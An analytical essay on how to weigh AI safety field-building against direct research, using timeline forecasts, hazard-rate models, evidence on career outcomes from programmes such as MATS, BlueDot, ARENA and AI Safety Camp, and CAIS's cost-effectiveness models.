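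Cook chose the inputs, and wrote that he thought about each for at least five minutes, but sometimes no longer. He assumed that capacity grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%, and that doubling the crunching in a year produces only 23% more direct work. That work loses value at a continuous rate of 50% a year, which leaves about 37% after two years. If AGI arrived this year, a community that had spent half its capacity this year would have a 50% chance of success in the easy case, 25% in the medium-difficulty case and 10% in the hard case.

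The model uses three forecasts of when AGI will arrive, with medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050. The forecasts date from 2022, when the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040. With the 2030 median, the community should crunch between 5% and 10% of its capacity each year. With the later medians, it should crunch no more than about 3% a year.

Crunched capacity is gone, whereas a researcher who spends a year on a paper can still recruit the year after, so these percentages are not shares of people. The comparable quantity in the h/b illustration is the growth a field gives up by doing research. If b is 0.5 and 20% of the field does research, the field grows by 40% a year instead of 50%. It gives up ten percentage points of growth, which equals the hazard rate of 0.1.

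The two models roughly agree on that measure. A constant hazard rate that puts the median eight years away, in 2030, is 8.7% a year, which is inside Cook and Corlouer's range for that median. For medians of 2040 and 2050, the rate is 3.9% and 2.5%, close to their 3%. If capacity would grow by 20% to 40% a year with everybody building the field, giving up 5 to 10 percentage points of growth means that between an eighth and a half of the community does direct work.

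In all of Cook and Corlouer's results, the heaviest crunching begins only after the most likely arrival date of AGI. One reader called this "super counterintuitive" and asked whether it discredited the model. Cook and Corlouer explain that waiting makes sense while capacity grows faster than the probability of AGI's arrival falls. At the most likely date, that probability has not yet begun to fall, so waiting another year still looks worthwhile.

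The result is less odd than it sounds because of the shape of their forecasts, which are log-normal distributions that rise quickly and have a long tail. For the 2040 median, they assumed a 75% chance of AGI by 2060. A curve that starts in 2022 and passes through those two points peaks around 2027, when there is only about a 13% chance that AGI has already arrived. A community can therefore start crunching after 2027 and probably still be ahead of AGI.

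However, the objection does identify a weakness. On the same curve, the yearly probability of AGI arriving never falls by more than about 6% a year, while capacity keeps growing by at least 20%. With linear returns, it would therefore always be better to keep building, as in the earlier illustration. Crunching happens only because its returns diminish and the chance of success cannot exceed 100%. If the community's growth levelled off, crunching would make sense earlier. Cook and Corlouer add that AGI has almost no chance of arriving in the first few years on their curves, and that more crunching at the start would make sense if that chance were higher.

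Another reader thought Cook's approach roughly right for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, but found mistakes large enough to make the numerical results unreliable. Cook replied that one mistake, about last-minute spending when AGI is known to be close, did not affect the main results, and that he had not yet gone through the others. The reader also pointed out that when several funders respond to one another, the problem becomes a game and needs a different model. New researchers face a similar problem, because each one's choice between research and field-building affects which is better for the next person.

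### What current forecasts imply

In *Broad Timelines*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord argues that planners should spread their expectations over a wide range of dates, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range. He forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away.

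Ord compares this with several other forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thinks 2028 is the most likely year, but gives only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval extends beyond 2050. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

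The table converts three of these medians, counted from 2026, into constant hazard rates, and applies the h/b rule to find the best share of direct research. The results are illustrative because none of the forecasters assumes a constant rate and each forecasts a different event. Human researchers might also stop mattering before or after any of these events.

| Forecast | Hazard rate | b = 0.1 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 |
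|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, median 2030 | 17% | 100% | 69% | 35% |
| Ord, median 2038 | 5.8% | 58% | 23% | 12% |
| Erdil, median 2045 | 3.6% | 36% | 15% | 7% |

The choice of forecast changes the result about as much as the choice of b. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's median and thinks a field-builder adds one researcher every ten years should want everyone to do research, while someone who accepts Erdil's median and a b of 0.5 should want almost everyone to work on field-building.

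A constant hazard rate also leaves out most of the uncertainty that Ord emphasises. Suppose the true hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.03. The average wait is then about 18 years, so at b = 0.5 the best share of research today is 11%. Using the average hazard rate of 0.165 would give 33%. Uncertainty favours building in this model because growth helps most if the deadline is distant. But this holds only if the field can keep growing for decades. If it plateaus after ten years, a deadline 30 years away increases an early recruit's value much less than it does in the model.

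Ord reaches a similar conclusion about slow projects with a shorter argument. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only one in five, so a book that needs about five years to have a real impact keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He had previously thought that AI was too close for him to write another book. His list of slow but potentially valuable projects also includes founding a research field, building a movement and training promising students. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an impact should still choose it about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

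The 80% covers only the risk that a project finishes too late. The deadline can also shorten how long a finished project is useful, which matters more for recruits because their value is spread over many years. With a constant hazard rate that matches Ord's median, the 40-year career in Bergal's naive case contains about 16 expected years before the deadline, and with Kokotajlo's median it contains about six. These are losses of 61% and 86%, but one recruit would still be worth several research-years if nobody else would have recruited them.

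Another reason Ord mentions to discount slow projects is that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work especially valuable today. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Even so, he suspects that people working on AI risk give too little weight to projects that need five years or more. He writes that they already hedge strongly against AI arriving early and may now be betting on it.

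### How soon recruits do useful work

Short timelines weaken the case for field-building less if recruits become useful quickly. Bergal, replying to a comment under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, said that many people, including some university students, become useful within a year. She therefore thought that most capacity-building still looked very good on very short timelines, with programmes for high-school students as a partial exception. Another commenter answered that high-school students sometimes take less than a year too. Both replies are impressions, and neither gives the share of recruits who take longer or never contribute.

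The careers Bergal describes in the post show how much the time it takes someone to start contributing depends on where you start counting. Marius Hobbhahn was handed a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of advanced AI, in his first week at university in 2015. He began AI safety research in 2022, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research. It took him seven years to go from receiving the book to doing research, but much less time to go from MATS to running a research organisation.

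Max Nadeau had three weeks to learn the material before he taught at a machine-learning bootcamp run by Redwood, and the teaching led to an internship there. Neel Nanda spent a year on three AI safety internships after his degree. He called his work in the first "kind of useless impact wise" and said his work in the second was not particularly impactful, though the second showed him that AI safety was a realistic career. Bergal chose these people because she thinks they do high-impact work, so they may have become useful sooner than most recruits.

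Under the simple switching rule with b = 0.5, recruits who need six months of training are worth seeking until two and a half years before the deadline. If they need seven years, as Hobbhahn did counting from first contact, recruiting should stop nine years before the deadline. If the hazard rate is constant and matches Ord's median, a recruit has a 94% chance of starting before the deadline if training takes one year, and a 67% chance if it takes seven. With Kokotajlo's median, the chances are 84% and 30%.

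Shorter timelines therefore favour training people who are nearly ready over introducing beginners. One commenter on Bergal's post, who expected AI to overtake human experts in 2028, would already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment for this reason. Setup time also matters. If a new organisation takes a year to admit its first participants, its founder has to add that year to the participants' training time, while somebody who joins an existing programme can start training people much sooner.

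However, training only people who are nearly ready uses up Cotton-Barratt's pool of near-members. This does little harm if only two or three years are left, since most beginners would arrive too late to refill the pool. But with ten or more years left, the field would run short of trainees while new ones still had time to contribute.

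## How many careers do programmes change?

The switching rules in the previous section depend on b, the number of researchers a full-time field-builder adds in a year. Programmes usually publish a different number. MATS, for example, reports 446 fellows in four years and says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. If that share holds for all 446, roughly 360 of them work in the field. But b includes only people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, plus the extra time worked by those who would otherwise have joined later.

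### Created, brought forward or accompanied

A programme creates a career when someone would never have entered the field without it. It brings a career forward when the person would have entered anyway, but later. It merely accompanies a career when the person would have started at the same time and done the same work anyway.

Suppose a programme has 20 alumni in the field, and each will do eight research-years before leaving or reaching the deadline. If the programme created all 20 careers, it added 160 research-years. If it brought them all forward by six months, it added 10, and if the alumni would have had the same careers anyway, it added none. Suppose also that the staff spent ten working years on the programme and could have done equally good research in that time. The field-building multiplier is then 16, 1 or 0, even though the number of alumni is the same in each case.

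A real programme will have a mixture. If it created three of the 20 careers, brought ten forward by six months and accompanied seven, it gained 29 research-years, 24 from the first group and 5 from the second. This estimate depends on judging a few cases correctly, because if one of the ten would never have entered the field without the programme, the total rises by 7.5 research-years, or about a quarter.

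The difference between creating a career and bringing one forward shrinks as the deadline approaches. A six-month head start is worth half a research-year whether eight or two years are left, provided the person would otherwise have started before the deadline. A created career is worth 16 times as much as that head start with eight years left, and four times as much with two.

Even if a programme leads a graduate to a career in the field that they would not otherwise have had, it may add little to the field's total research if another applicant would have done the graduate's job almost as well. A full estimate therefore has to account for what would have happened to both the job and the graduate without the programme.

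BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment course impact* compares how many participants worked on AI safety before and after the course. BlueDot Impact accepted 342 of 450 applicants and judged from their applications that 18 of them already worked on AI safety. In 2024 it surveyed alumni and looked through their LinkedIn profiles, websites and blog posts. It concluded that 123 were now working on AI safety roughly full time, an increase of 105.

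Of those 105 people, 20 had applied with no plan to work in AI safety, and BlueDot Impact believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already hoped to enter the field, and BlueDot credits the course with helping them find useful roles sooner, but does not estimate how much sooner. If each career counts as eight research-years, creating 20 careers adds 160 research-years. Saving each of the other 85 people six months would add 42.5 research-years, and the course would have to save them almost two years on average to match the 160.

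The 20 careers are 16% of the alumni in the field, not far from the 10% that 80,000 Hours assumed for BlueDot Impact's programmes as a whole. However, the estimate relies on what people wrote in 2022 and remembered in 2024. Somebody who applies for an alignment course with no career plans is already curious about alignment, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 might have led them into the field anyway. A before-and-after comparison includes the effects of everything else that changed in those two years. BlueDot Impact does not report the survey's response rate or how many of the 108 applicants it turned down also entered the field.

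### Surveys of people in the field

Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving took the opposite approach and asked people in the field how they had got there. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes the team's 2020 and 2023 surveys of people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of research and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. In one question, the team asked for the four most important influences on their career without suggesting any answers, and some people named their partner or their own curiosity.

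In 2023, 60% of the 329 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team funded. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and EA Global, a series of effective altruism conferences, at 12%. Another common answer, at 11%, was the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of alignment research, while only six people named MATS.

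Bergal warns that the sample may not be representative. Her team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves. Respondents also knew the survey came from a funder, which may have made them think of the programmes it funds. Her team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data.

The data are also old and mainly capture influences from 2020 to 2022. MATS had only just started then, so its low count is a poor guide to its effect now. Bergal thinks far more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, whereas newcomers now often encounter AI safety directly. She still expects university groups, courses and events to have large effects, but advises against applying the old figures to today's programmes.

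Even a recent, representative survey of this kind would leave out people who attended a university group and then chose another field. It also wouldn't show how many of the 82 people who named a university group would have entered the field without one. Someone could count a group among the four most important influences on their career even if it saved them only a few months.

The individual accounts that Bergal collected show more clearly what programmes change. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, became interested in AI safety through friends in Oxford's effective altruism group. Brewer guessed that having such people around brought this interest forward by about six months. On that estimate, the group added half a research-year, although its organisers could count Brewer's whole career as a change they had caused. But Brewer also said that the early interest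 led to a summer fellowship, so the effect may have been larger.

Julian Hazell, a colleague of Brewer's, thinks he would probably have gone into AI governance eventually, but he credits a career grant and a fellowship at the research organisation GovAI with making him useful much sooner.

Marius Hobbhahn's case is harder to classify. He had begun his research career before MATS, but he says that Apollo Research would definitely not exist without the programme. Asking only whether he would have become a researcher anyway leaves out Apollo and everyone it has since hired.

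### What alumni do afterwards

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% worked on alignment, with 49% in jobs or internships and 29% doing independent research. The response rate implies about 157 alumni, so the true share working on alignment could range from about 36%, if none of those who didn't reply did so, to about 90%, if all of them did.

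In the same survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but the published figure combines the two answers. On a separate question, 24% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month, including 10% who put the gain at more than six months. These answers are weak evidence about careers, because the most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers share ideas, and somebody who would not have written one post might have written another.

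Thirty percent of MATS alumni would have taken part without any stipend, which in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month. People that determined might have found another way into the field, though perhaps more slowly. MATS also asked scholars in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done otherwise. Respondents could give several answers, and 24% named alignment research without a mentor, while 21% named a job at a technology company outside alignment. For those who would have done research alone, MATS improved their work that winter but did not add to the number of researchers. Some of those who would have taken technology jobs might also have moved into alignment later.

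Programmes can also put people off. One respondent to the 2024 survey said the experience had been slightly negative and had slowed their involvement in the field. Another said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, but was unsure whether going into it was a good thing. Bringing someone into the field is a gain only if their work there is useful and better than what they would have done instead.

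A more recent MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies. MATS treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to respond. It also reports the share working at AI safety organisations inconsistently, as 50% to 80% or more in the written summary but 83% to 100% in the table, depending on the cohort.

The answers about how MATS helped are more informative. Among respondents, 32 mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills can increase the amount of good research in the field. A stronger CV or a reference may only help one applicant get a job ahead of another, although employers also benefit if it helps them choose the better candidate.

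ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine-learning skills for AI safety, has published some of the newest results. Its May and June 2026 programme received 571 applications, and 26 people finished. All 26 answered a survey on the last day, so no replies are missing, but the survey was too early to show what they did next.

Six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but all had received their offers before the course began. Another six were applying for jobs, including two whose applications came about through ARENA or the shared office that hosts it. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", although neither had a job yet. Eight participants had come from AI safety work or another fellowship.

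ARENA participants estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average. By their estimates, the course saved nearly five weeks each, or about 2.3 years across all 26 people. However, one participant said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, and a comparison of study times leaves out most of the benefit for someone who would never have finished it alone.

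MATS is now trying to measure its impact more carefully. Its job advertisement *Impact Analyst* (2026), updated in September, describes MATS's understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will estimate, among other things, the value of one more fellow or mentor.

### Rejected applicants

None of these programmes has published a comparison of its alumni with the applicants it rejected, and no such study seems to exist for any AI safety training programme. This is a serious gap, because rejected applicants are the most obvious source of evidence about what alumni would have done without the programme.

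Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* is an outside evaluation of a programme in which newcomers work on research projects in teams. The camp's organisers commissioned it from Arb Research, whose two directors had attended the camp. Holton investigated independently, although the directors and organisers could comment before publication. Even a fully independent evaluator would need something to compare alumni with, because people who join such a camp are usually interested in AI safety already, and some of them would have become more involved without it.

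A fair way to estimate a programme's effect on careers is to compare applicants who scored just above the cut-off with those who scored just below it, since small errors in scoring may have decided who got in. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and researchers have used it to study early-career grants and start-up accelerators. Comparing everyone accepted with everyone rejected would be misleading, because the accepted applicants were probably stronger to begin with.

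Suppose an evaluator compares 100 people who narrowly got into a programme with 100 who narrowly missed out. After 18 months, 70 of those admitted work in AI safety, compared with 55 of those rejected. This suggests that the programme put 15 more people in the field by that date, but it may only have got them there sooner. If the figures after five years are 70 and 68, the programme created about two careers and led about 13 other people to start sooner.

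This comparison needs large groups. With 100 people in each, the margin of error on a gap of 15 percentage points is about 13 points either way. With 26 in each, the size of ARENA's latest class, it is about 26 points, so several programmes would have to pool their data. Many rejected applicants will have joined another programme, so the comparison measures what one programme adds to a field that already has others. This is still useful to somebody deciding whether to start or expand a programme.

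Competition for jobs can also make a programme appear to add people to the field when it only changes who gets hired. Suppose that without the programme, 125 of the 200 people would have found jobs in the field, split about evenly between the two groups. If the programme only helps its graduates win jobs ahead of the others, 70 graduates and 55 of the others might find jobs. The evaluator would find a gap of 15 points even though the field still had 125 people. To detect this, the evaluator would have to ask employers whom they would have hired otherwise, or whether they would have left the post empty.

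A study of applicants near the cut-off also provides little evidence about the strongest applicants. They may do much of a cohort's most valuable work, but they are also the most likely to succeed without help. Starting one exceptional researcher's career a year earlier could be worth more than creating an average career with only a few months left, and a count of people in jobs would not show this.

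### Dividing the credit

Even if each programme measures its own effect correctly, their totals can add up to more careers than the field has gained, because several programmes often help the same person. Brewer found 80,000 Hours before university, joined the Oxford group, applied for the ERA fellowship after someone from the group suggested it, and then did the GovAI fellowship. All four organisations could list Brewer as a success. Similarly, a respondent to the 2023 survey could name a university group, 80,000 Hours and EA Global, so adding their percentages would count some people three times.

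Several organisations can each be right to claim full credit for the same career. Adam Kaufman thinks that the Harvard group, the retreat and his time at Redwood each probably made a decisive difference to his career. If a career needs a student group, an adviser and a fellowship, removing any one of them prevents it. A funder who adds up their effects then counts one career three times.

Adding up the separate effects can also give too low a total. If any one of the three would have been enough, removing just one changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero. The sum is then zero even if nobody would have entered the field with all three absent.

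Most cases probably fall somewhere in between. In the following invented example, 100 similar students can each receive help from the group, the adviser and the fellowship. The number who enter the field depends on which combination they receive:

- no help: 10
- the group alone: 20
- the adviser alone: 15
- the fellowship alone: 20
- the group and the adviser: 40
- the adviser and the fellowship: 40
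- the group and the fellowship: 60
- all three: 90

If all 100 students receive all three kinds of help, 90 enter the field, and 80 of those careers would not have happened otherwise. The table shows how many careers each programme is credited with under different ways of counting.

| Method | Group | Adviser | Fellowship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all alumni in the field | 90 | 90 | 90 | 270 |
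| Ask alumni to divide the credit | 27 | 9 | 54 | 90 |
| Marginal effects | 50 | 30 | 50 | 130 |
| Shapley values | 31 | 18 | 31 | 80 |

The second row assumes that alumni give the group 30% of the credit on average, the adviser 10% and the fellowship 60%. This is the easiest remedy, since it needs only one survey question, and it prevents the same career from counting three times. But the total is still 90, because it includes the ten people who would have entered anyway. Letting respondents assign part of the credit to their own plans would help, though they may still recall the fellowship that came just before their first job more readily than a conversation several years earlier.

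A programme's marginal effect is the number of careers lost if it disappears and the others continue. Without the fellowship, 40 students would enter the field instead of 90, so its marginal effect is 50. Each marginal effect is correct on its own, but adding the three overstates the total. The sum is 130, more than the 80 careers created, because the programmes work better together than separately.

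The Shapley value divides the 80 careers among the programmes without counting any career twice. It averages the number of careers each programme adds across every order in which the programmes could have been introduced. The group comes first in two of the six orders and adds 10 careers each time. It adds 25 when it follows only the adviser, 40 when it follows only the fellowship, and 50 in each of the two orders where it comes last. Its average is 185/6, or about 31 careers.

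Shapley values are useful for dividing credit among several programmes, but they require an estimate for every combination of programmes, which means eight estimates for three programmes and 1,024 for ten. No AI safety programme has yet published a reliable estimate of what happens to people who miss even one programme, so any Shapley values for the field would be based mostly on guesses.

Shapley values can also lead to a bad decision about a single programme. Suppose the fellowship's staff could create 40 careers by doing something else. They should switch if they go by the fellowship's Shapley value of 31, but if the other two programmes continue, the field would lose 50 careers and gain 40.

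Marginal effects can mislead a funder who is responsible for all the programmes at once. In the earlier example, one career needs all three programmes. If each programme uses resources that could have created half a career elsewhere, each looks worthwhile, because closing it would lose a whole career. Together, however, the three create one career with resources that could have created one and a half elsewhere. The funder should compare the whole set with the alternatives before judging individual programmes.

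Someone starting a career usually controls only her own time, so she needs to know the marginal effect of her own work rather than the effect of the whole programme. If a fellowship that creates 50 careers would have created 47 without her, her joining the staff adds three careers.

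## Research-years gained per dollar

A count of careers leaves out how good the recruits' research is, when they do it and what the programme cost. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that does safety research and runs training programmes, published cost-effectiveness models designed to include all three. CAIS had commissioned the models to help it choose between programmes. They use costs and judgements from that time, so the results are not a guide to today's prices.

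### Quality-adjusted research years

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses the quality-adjusted research year (QARY) as its unit. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done today by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work is on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resistant to inputs designed to fool them.

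Other work counts for more or less than this standard, and each weight is an exchange rate between hours. If CAIS would trade ten hours of a PhD student's work for one hour of otherwise similar work by a scientist, the student's weight is 0.1. The expected QARYs from one participant are

researcher type × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

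with the integral running over the next 60 years. The modellers calculate this once with the programme and once without it, and the difference is the programme's benefit. They then divide by the cost.

The introductory example is a programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each student will graduate in two years and has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working on adversarial robustness for 58 years. That makes 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 expected quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) per student. Without the programme, the students would work on topics with no relevance to safety, which count as zero. The programme therefore adds 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

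### From a stipend to a result

One real programme in the models pays stipends to undergraduates who do research on machine-learning safety. Almost all of its $50,000 budget goes on costs that rise with the number of students. If each student were worth 1.16 QARYs, as in the simple example, the total would be 28 QARYs, which implies about 24 students at a little over $2,000 each.

The modellers next replace the flat 2% with a series of hurdles. A student has to pursue safety research seriously, perhaps get into a leading PhD programme, and then find a post at a strong research institution. They weight a professor at 10, a scientist at 1, and an engineer or PhD student at 0.1. Someone finishing a PhD has a higher expected weight, about 0.67, because of the jobs that may follow. These changes raise the total from 28 to 130.

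Adjusting for ability and relevance raises the figure again, to 900. The students' average ability is about 1, so nearly all of this increase comes from relevance. This implies that the stipends move students towards topics that CAIS values several times as highly as adversarial robustness.

The last step cuts the total from 900 to 17. It allows for lower productivity early in a career, people leaving AI research, and a 20% research discount rate, which makes a research-year worth 20% less for each year of delay. At that rate, the 58-year career in the simple example is worth 2.9 research-years today, even if the researcher never leaves. Dividing 17 QARYs by $50,000 gives 340 per million dollars, or about 0.7 of a QARY per student.

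The modellers apply the same steps to the other student programmes. The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day programme for high-school students that offered scholarships and taught mainly rationality, with some AI safety. MLSS was a summer course for undergraduates that CAIS had discontinued by 2023. The student group is a composite of well-funded groups at top universities. The table shows how QARYs per million dollars change with each step.

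| Step | Atlas | MLSS | Student group | Undergraduate stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Chance of a research post, researcher type | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, discounting | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

Atlas comes last mainly because it cost roughly $80,000 per participant. MLSS was much cheaper, but the modellers thought it had little effect on what its students later worked on. The student group loses less than the others in the last step because some of its members are PhD students, who start research sooner.

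The modellers had not discussed the Atlas inputs with its main organisers because the organisers were too busy, and they say they tried to err on the side of optimism for outside programmes. They also count only technical safety research, so Atlas's score excludes any other benefits.

### Comparison with paying a researcher

Two baselines represent direct research. In one, a funder pays $500,000 for a scientist to spend a year studying trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model. In the other, a funder pays $250,000 for a PhD student to study them for five years. CAIS also used the models to assess three events for working researchers: a trojan-detection competition, a workshop at NeurIPS, which is one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and a social at the same conference.

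| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Baseline: PhD student, five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: scientist, one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan detection competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
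| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

On these figures, a dollar spent on stipends gains twice as much research as one spent on the scientist. The student group gains slightly less than the scientist, and MLSS gains about a ninth as much.

In the model, one scientist produces 84 research-years in a year, excluding the work of anyone they later mentor. The baseline scientist is ten times as able as the average machine-learning researcher, and CAIS considers trojans ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these factors gives 100. In reply to a reader's question, the modellers said that discounting within the year and productivity slightly below its peak reduce this to 84.

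For the PhD student, the reply multiplies the same 100 by 0.5 for productivity, 0.1 for researcher type, five years, and 0.5 for discounting, which gives 12.5. The modellers said that more exact inputs give 8.4, close to the 8.7 in the table.

The scientist's tenfold ability makes direct research look much better than it would for most people. Participants in the student programmes have an average ability of about 1, except the student group's PhD students, who average 1.5. If the scientist's ability were 1, the baseline would fall from 170 to about 17 QARYs per million dollars. Stipends would then be 20 times as cost-effective as direct research, the student group would be eight times as cost-effective, and MLSS would be about equal to direct research.

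The same difference matters to someone choosing how to spend a year. The models count staff time as a wage cost, not as lost research, so they do not give a field-building multiplier. Suppose running the student group takes one year of a scientist's time. If she is as able as the baseline scientist, she gives up 84 QARYs of work on trojans to gain 50, while a scientist of average ability gives up 8.4 for the same gain.

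Readers also asked where the ability weights came from. One asked how the modellers had estimated differences in ability between programmes, and which inputs rested on evidence from the programmes rather than on CAIS's own views. Another found every ability setting equal to 1 in the published code and asked where the factor of ten was. Neither question has a reply under the post. The published figure of 84 can't be right without the factor of ten, so the modellers probably did use it, but it's unclear where they entered it.

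The modellers surveyed people who run such programmes and drew on CAIS staff, but they describe most assumptions as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency. The results depend most on which topics are considered relevant, and they estimate that switching between two plausible views on this could change a programme's result by a factor of 1,000. When they varied less contentious inputs, such as wages and job prospects, most results changed by less than a factor of about three.

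### How a conference social came out on top

The NeurIPS social cost $5,200, or about $15 per attendee, based on a rough estimate of how many people stayed for more than five minutes. The modellers assumed that the event shifted attendees' later research very slightly towards topics CAIS considers important.

One reader worked through the code and found that the average relevance of attendees' research rose from about 0.21 to 0.26, on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1. The change lasts for years and some attendees are professors, who have a weight of 10, so it adds up to about half a QARY per person. The reader was surprised that a social could do so much. At $15 per person, that is roughly 30,000 QARYs per million dollars, so the result depends almost entirely on a tiny cost and a small assumed change in what people work on.

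The modellers estimated such changes by asking the people who ran the programmes what they believed. They say this method is not robust enough for such an important input, and recommend comparing participants' research before and after an event with that of a control group. If the true change were a hundredth of the assumed one, the social would still produce 290 QARYs per million dollars, more than the scientist. If the social had no lasting effect, it would produce almost none. A change of either size would be very hard to detect in a few hundred people's publications.

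The social's ratio is also a poor guide to what a funder could achieve with a larger budget, since nobody could expect a million dollars spent on one social to gain 29,000 QARYs. The workshop has the same problem on a smaller scale. In the models, a hypothetical version with $75,000 less prize money still gains 250 of the original 360 QARYs. The extra $75,000 therefore buys 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per million dollars, less than half the workshop's average of 3,300.

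### The research discount rate

CAIS's modellers justify the 20% discount rate by arguing that new research topics in machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so early contributors work on something more neglected and have more influence over its direction. They contrast a field of three researchers with one of 300. They think interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, might now have 20% more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. They consider even a 30% rate plausible, and add that shorter timelines would also raise the rate.

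Valuing each year's research as the logarithm of that year's effort has a similar effect. In a field that grows by 25% a year, it implies an annual discount of 20%.

The modellers acknowledge others' view that the most useful safety research may need more advanced AI models or better concepts, which would make later work worth more. They answer that existing language models already show forms of deception and power-seeking that researchers can study, and that benchmarks and tests are likely to remain useful even if AI systems change. Their answer supports doing some research early but does not establish a rate of 20%.

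The discount rate matters most when research is several years away. An undergraduate two years from graduating might finish a PhD in about eight years. At a 20% annual discount, a research-year then is worth 0.8⁸, or 0.17, of one today, so it takes about six later years to match one now. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, 1/1.2⁸, or 0.23, of a later year is enough. The two assumptions give values for the same student's work that differ by a factor of about 26.

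That is enough to reverse a choice between training students and influencing people who already do research. Suppose a grant could produce three research-years now through a programme for professionals, or ten research-years in eight years through a programme for students. If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, the students' ten years are worth 1.7 research-years now, so the professional programme is better. With no discount they are worth ten, and if research gains 20% in value each year, they are worth 43. The two programmes are equal if the yearly loss is about 14%.

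The ranking in CAIS's models changes in a similar way. At a 20% discount rate, the trojan competition beats undergraduate stipends by 390 to 340. Before the step that includes discounting, stipends lead by 18,000 to 5,500. Some of that change comes from productivity and people leaving AI research, but students lose more from discounting because their research starts later. At very low discount rates, stipends rank first. The student group, by contrast, is the best of the four student programmes at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

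A discount based only on the field's growth does not account for a deadline. For example, assuming a constant hazard rate with Ord's median of 2038 would raise the number of research-years needed in eight years' time from six to about 9.5. With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, the number would be about 24.

### Recruits who bring in others

The QARY formula counts participants' own research but not the research of anyone they later recruit. The weight of 10 for professors might reflect some of their students' work, but the modellers define it only as an exchange rate between hours.

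The models discount future research because the field will have grown, but they leave out later recruits, so no programme gets credit for causing that growth. At a 20% annual discount, ten years of work by a recruit who starts today are worth about four years of work done today. If the recruit also brings in others, directly and indirectly, fast enough to keep up with 25% annual growth in the field, their combined work is worth ten, and the models understate the value of recruitment by a factor of 2.5. If all the growth comes from elsewhere, four is the right figure.

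The baselines leave out comparable benefits of direct research. They include no effect of the scientist's work after the funding ends, so a paper gets no extra credit for drawing other people into the subject.

### The cost of a new researcher

A simpler approach is to divide a programme's cost by the number of researchers it creates. Holton and Yagudin did this for AI Safety Camp in their 2024 assessment for Arb Research. They examined the publication records of 101 participants from three online camps. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. After excluding people who already had research experience in AI or related fields, Holton and Yagudin judged that eight of the 101 had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

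They also surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 replied, about a tenth of the total. Four of them (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in starting them on alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the share would be 1.6%. Holton estimated the share at 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence.

The organisers proposed to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants. The cost per new researcher then ranges from $6,000 (the low budget, with 10% of participants becoming researchers) to $60,000 (the high budget, with 5%). The often-repeated figure of $30,000 combines the high budget with the 10% rate. If the true rate were 1.6%, each new researcher would cost about $190,000 on the high budget.

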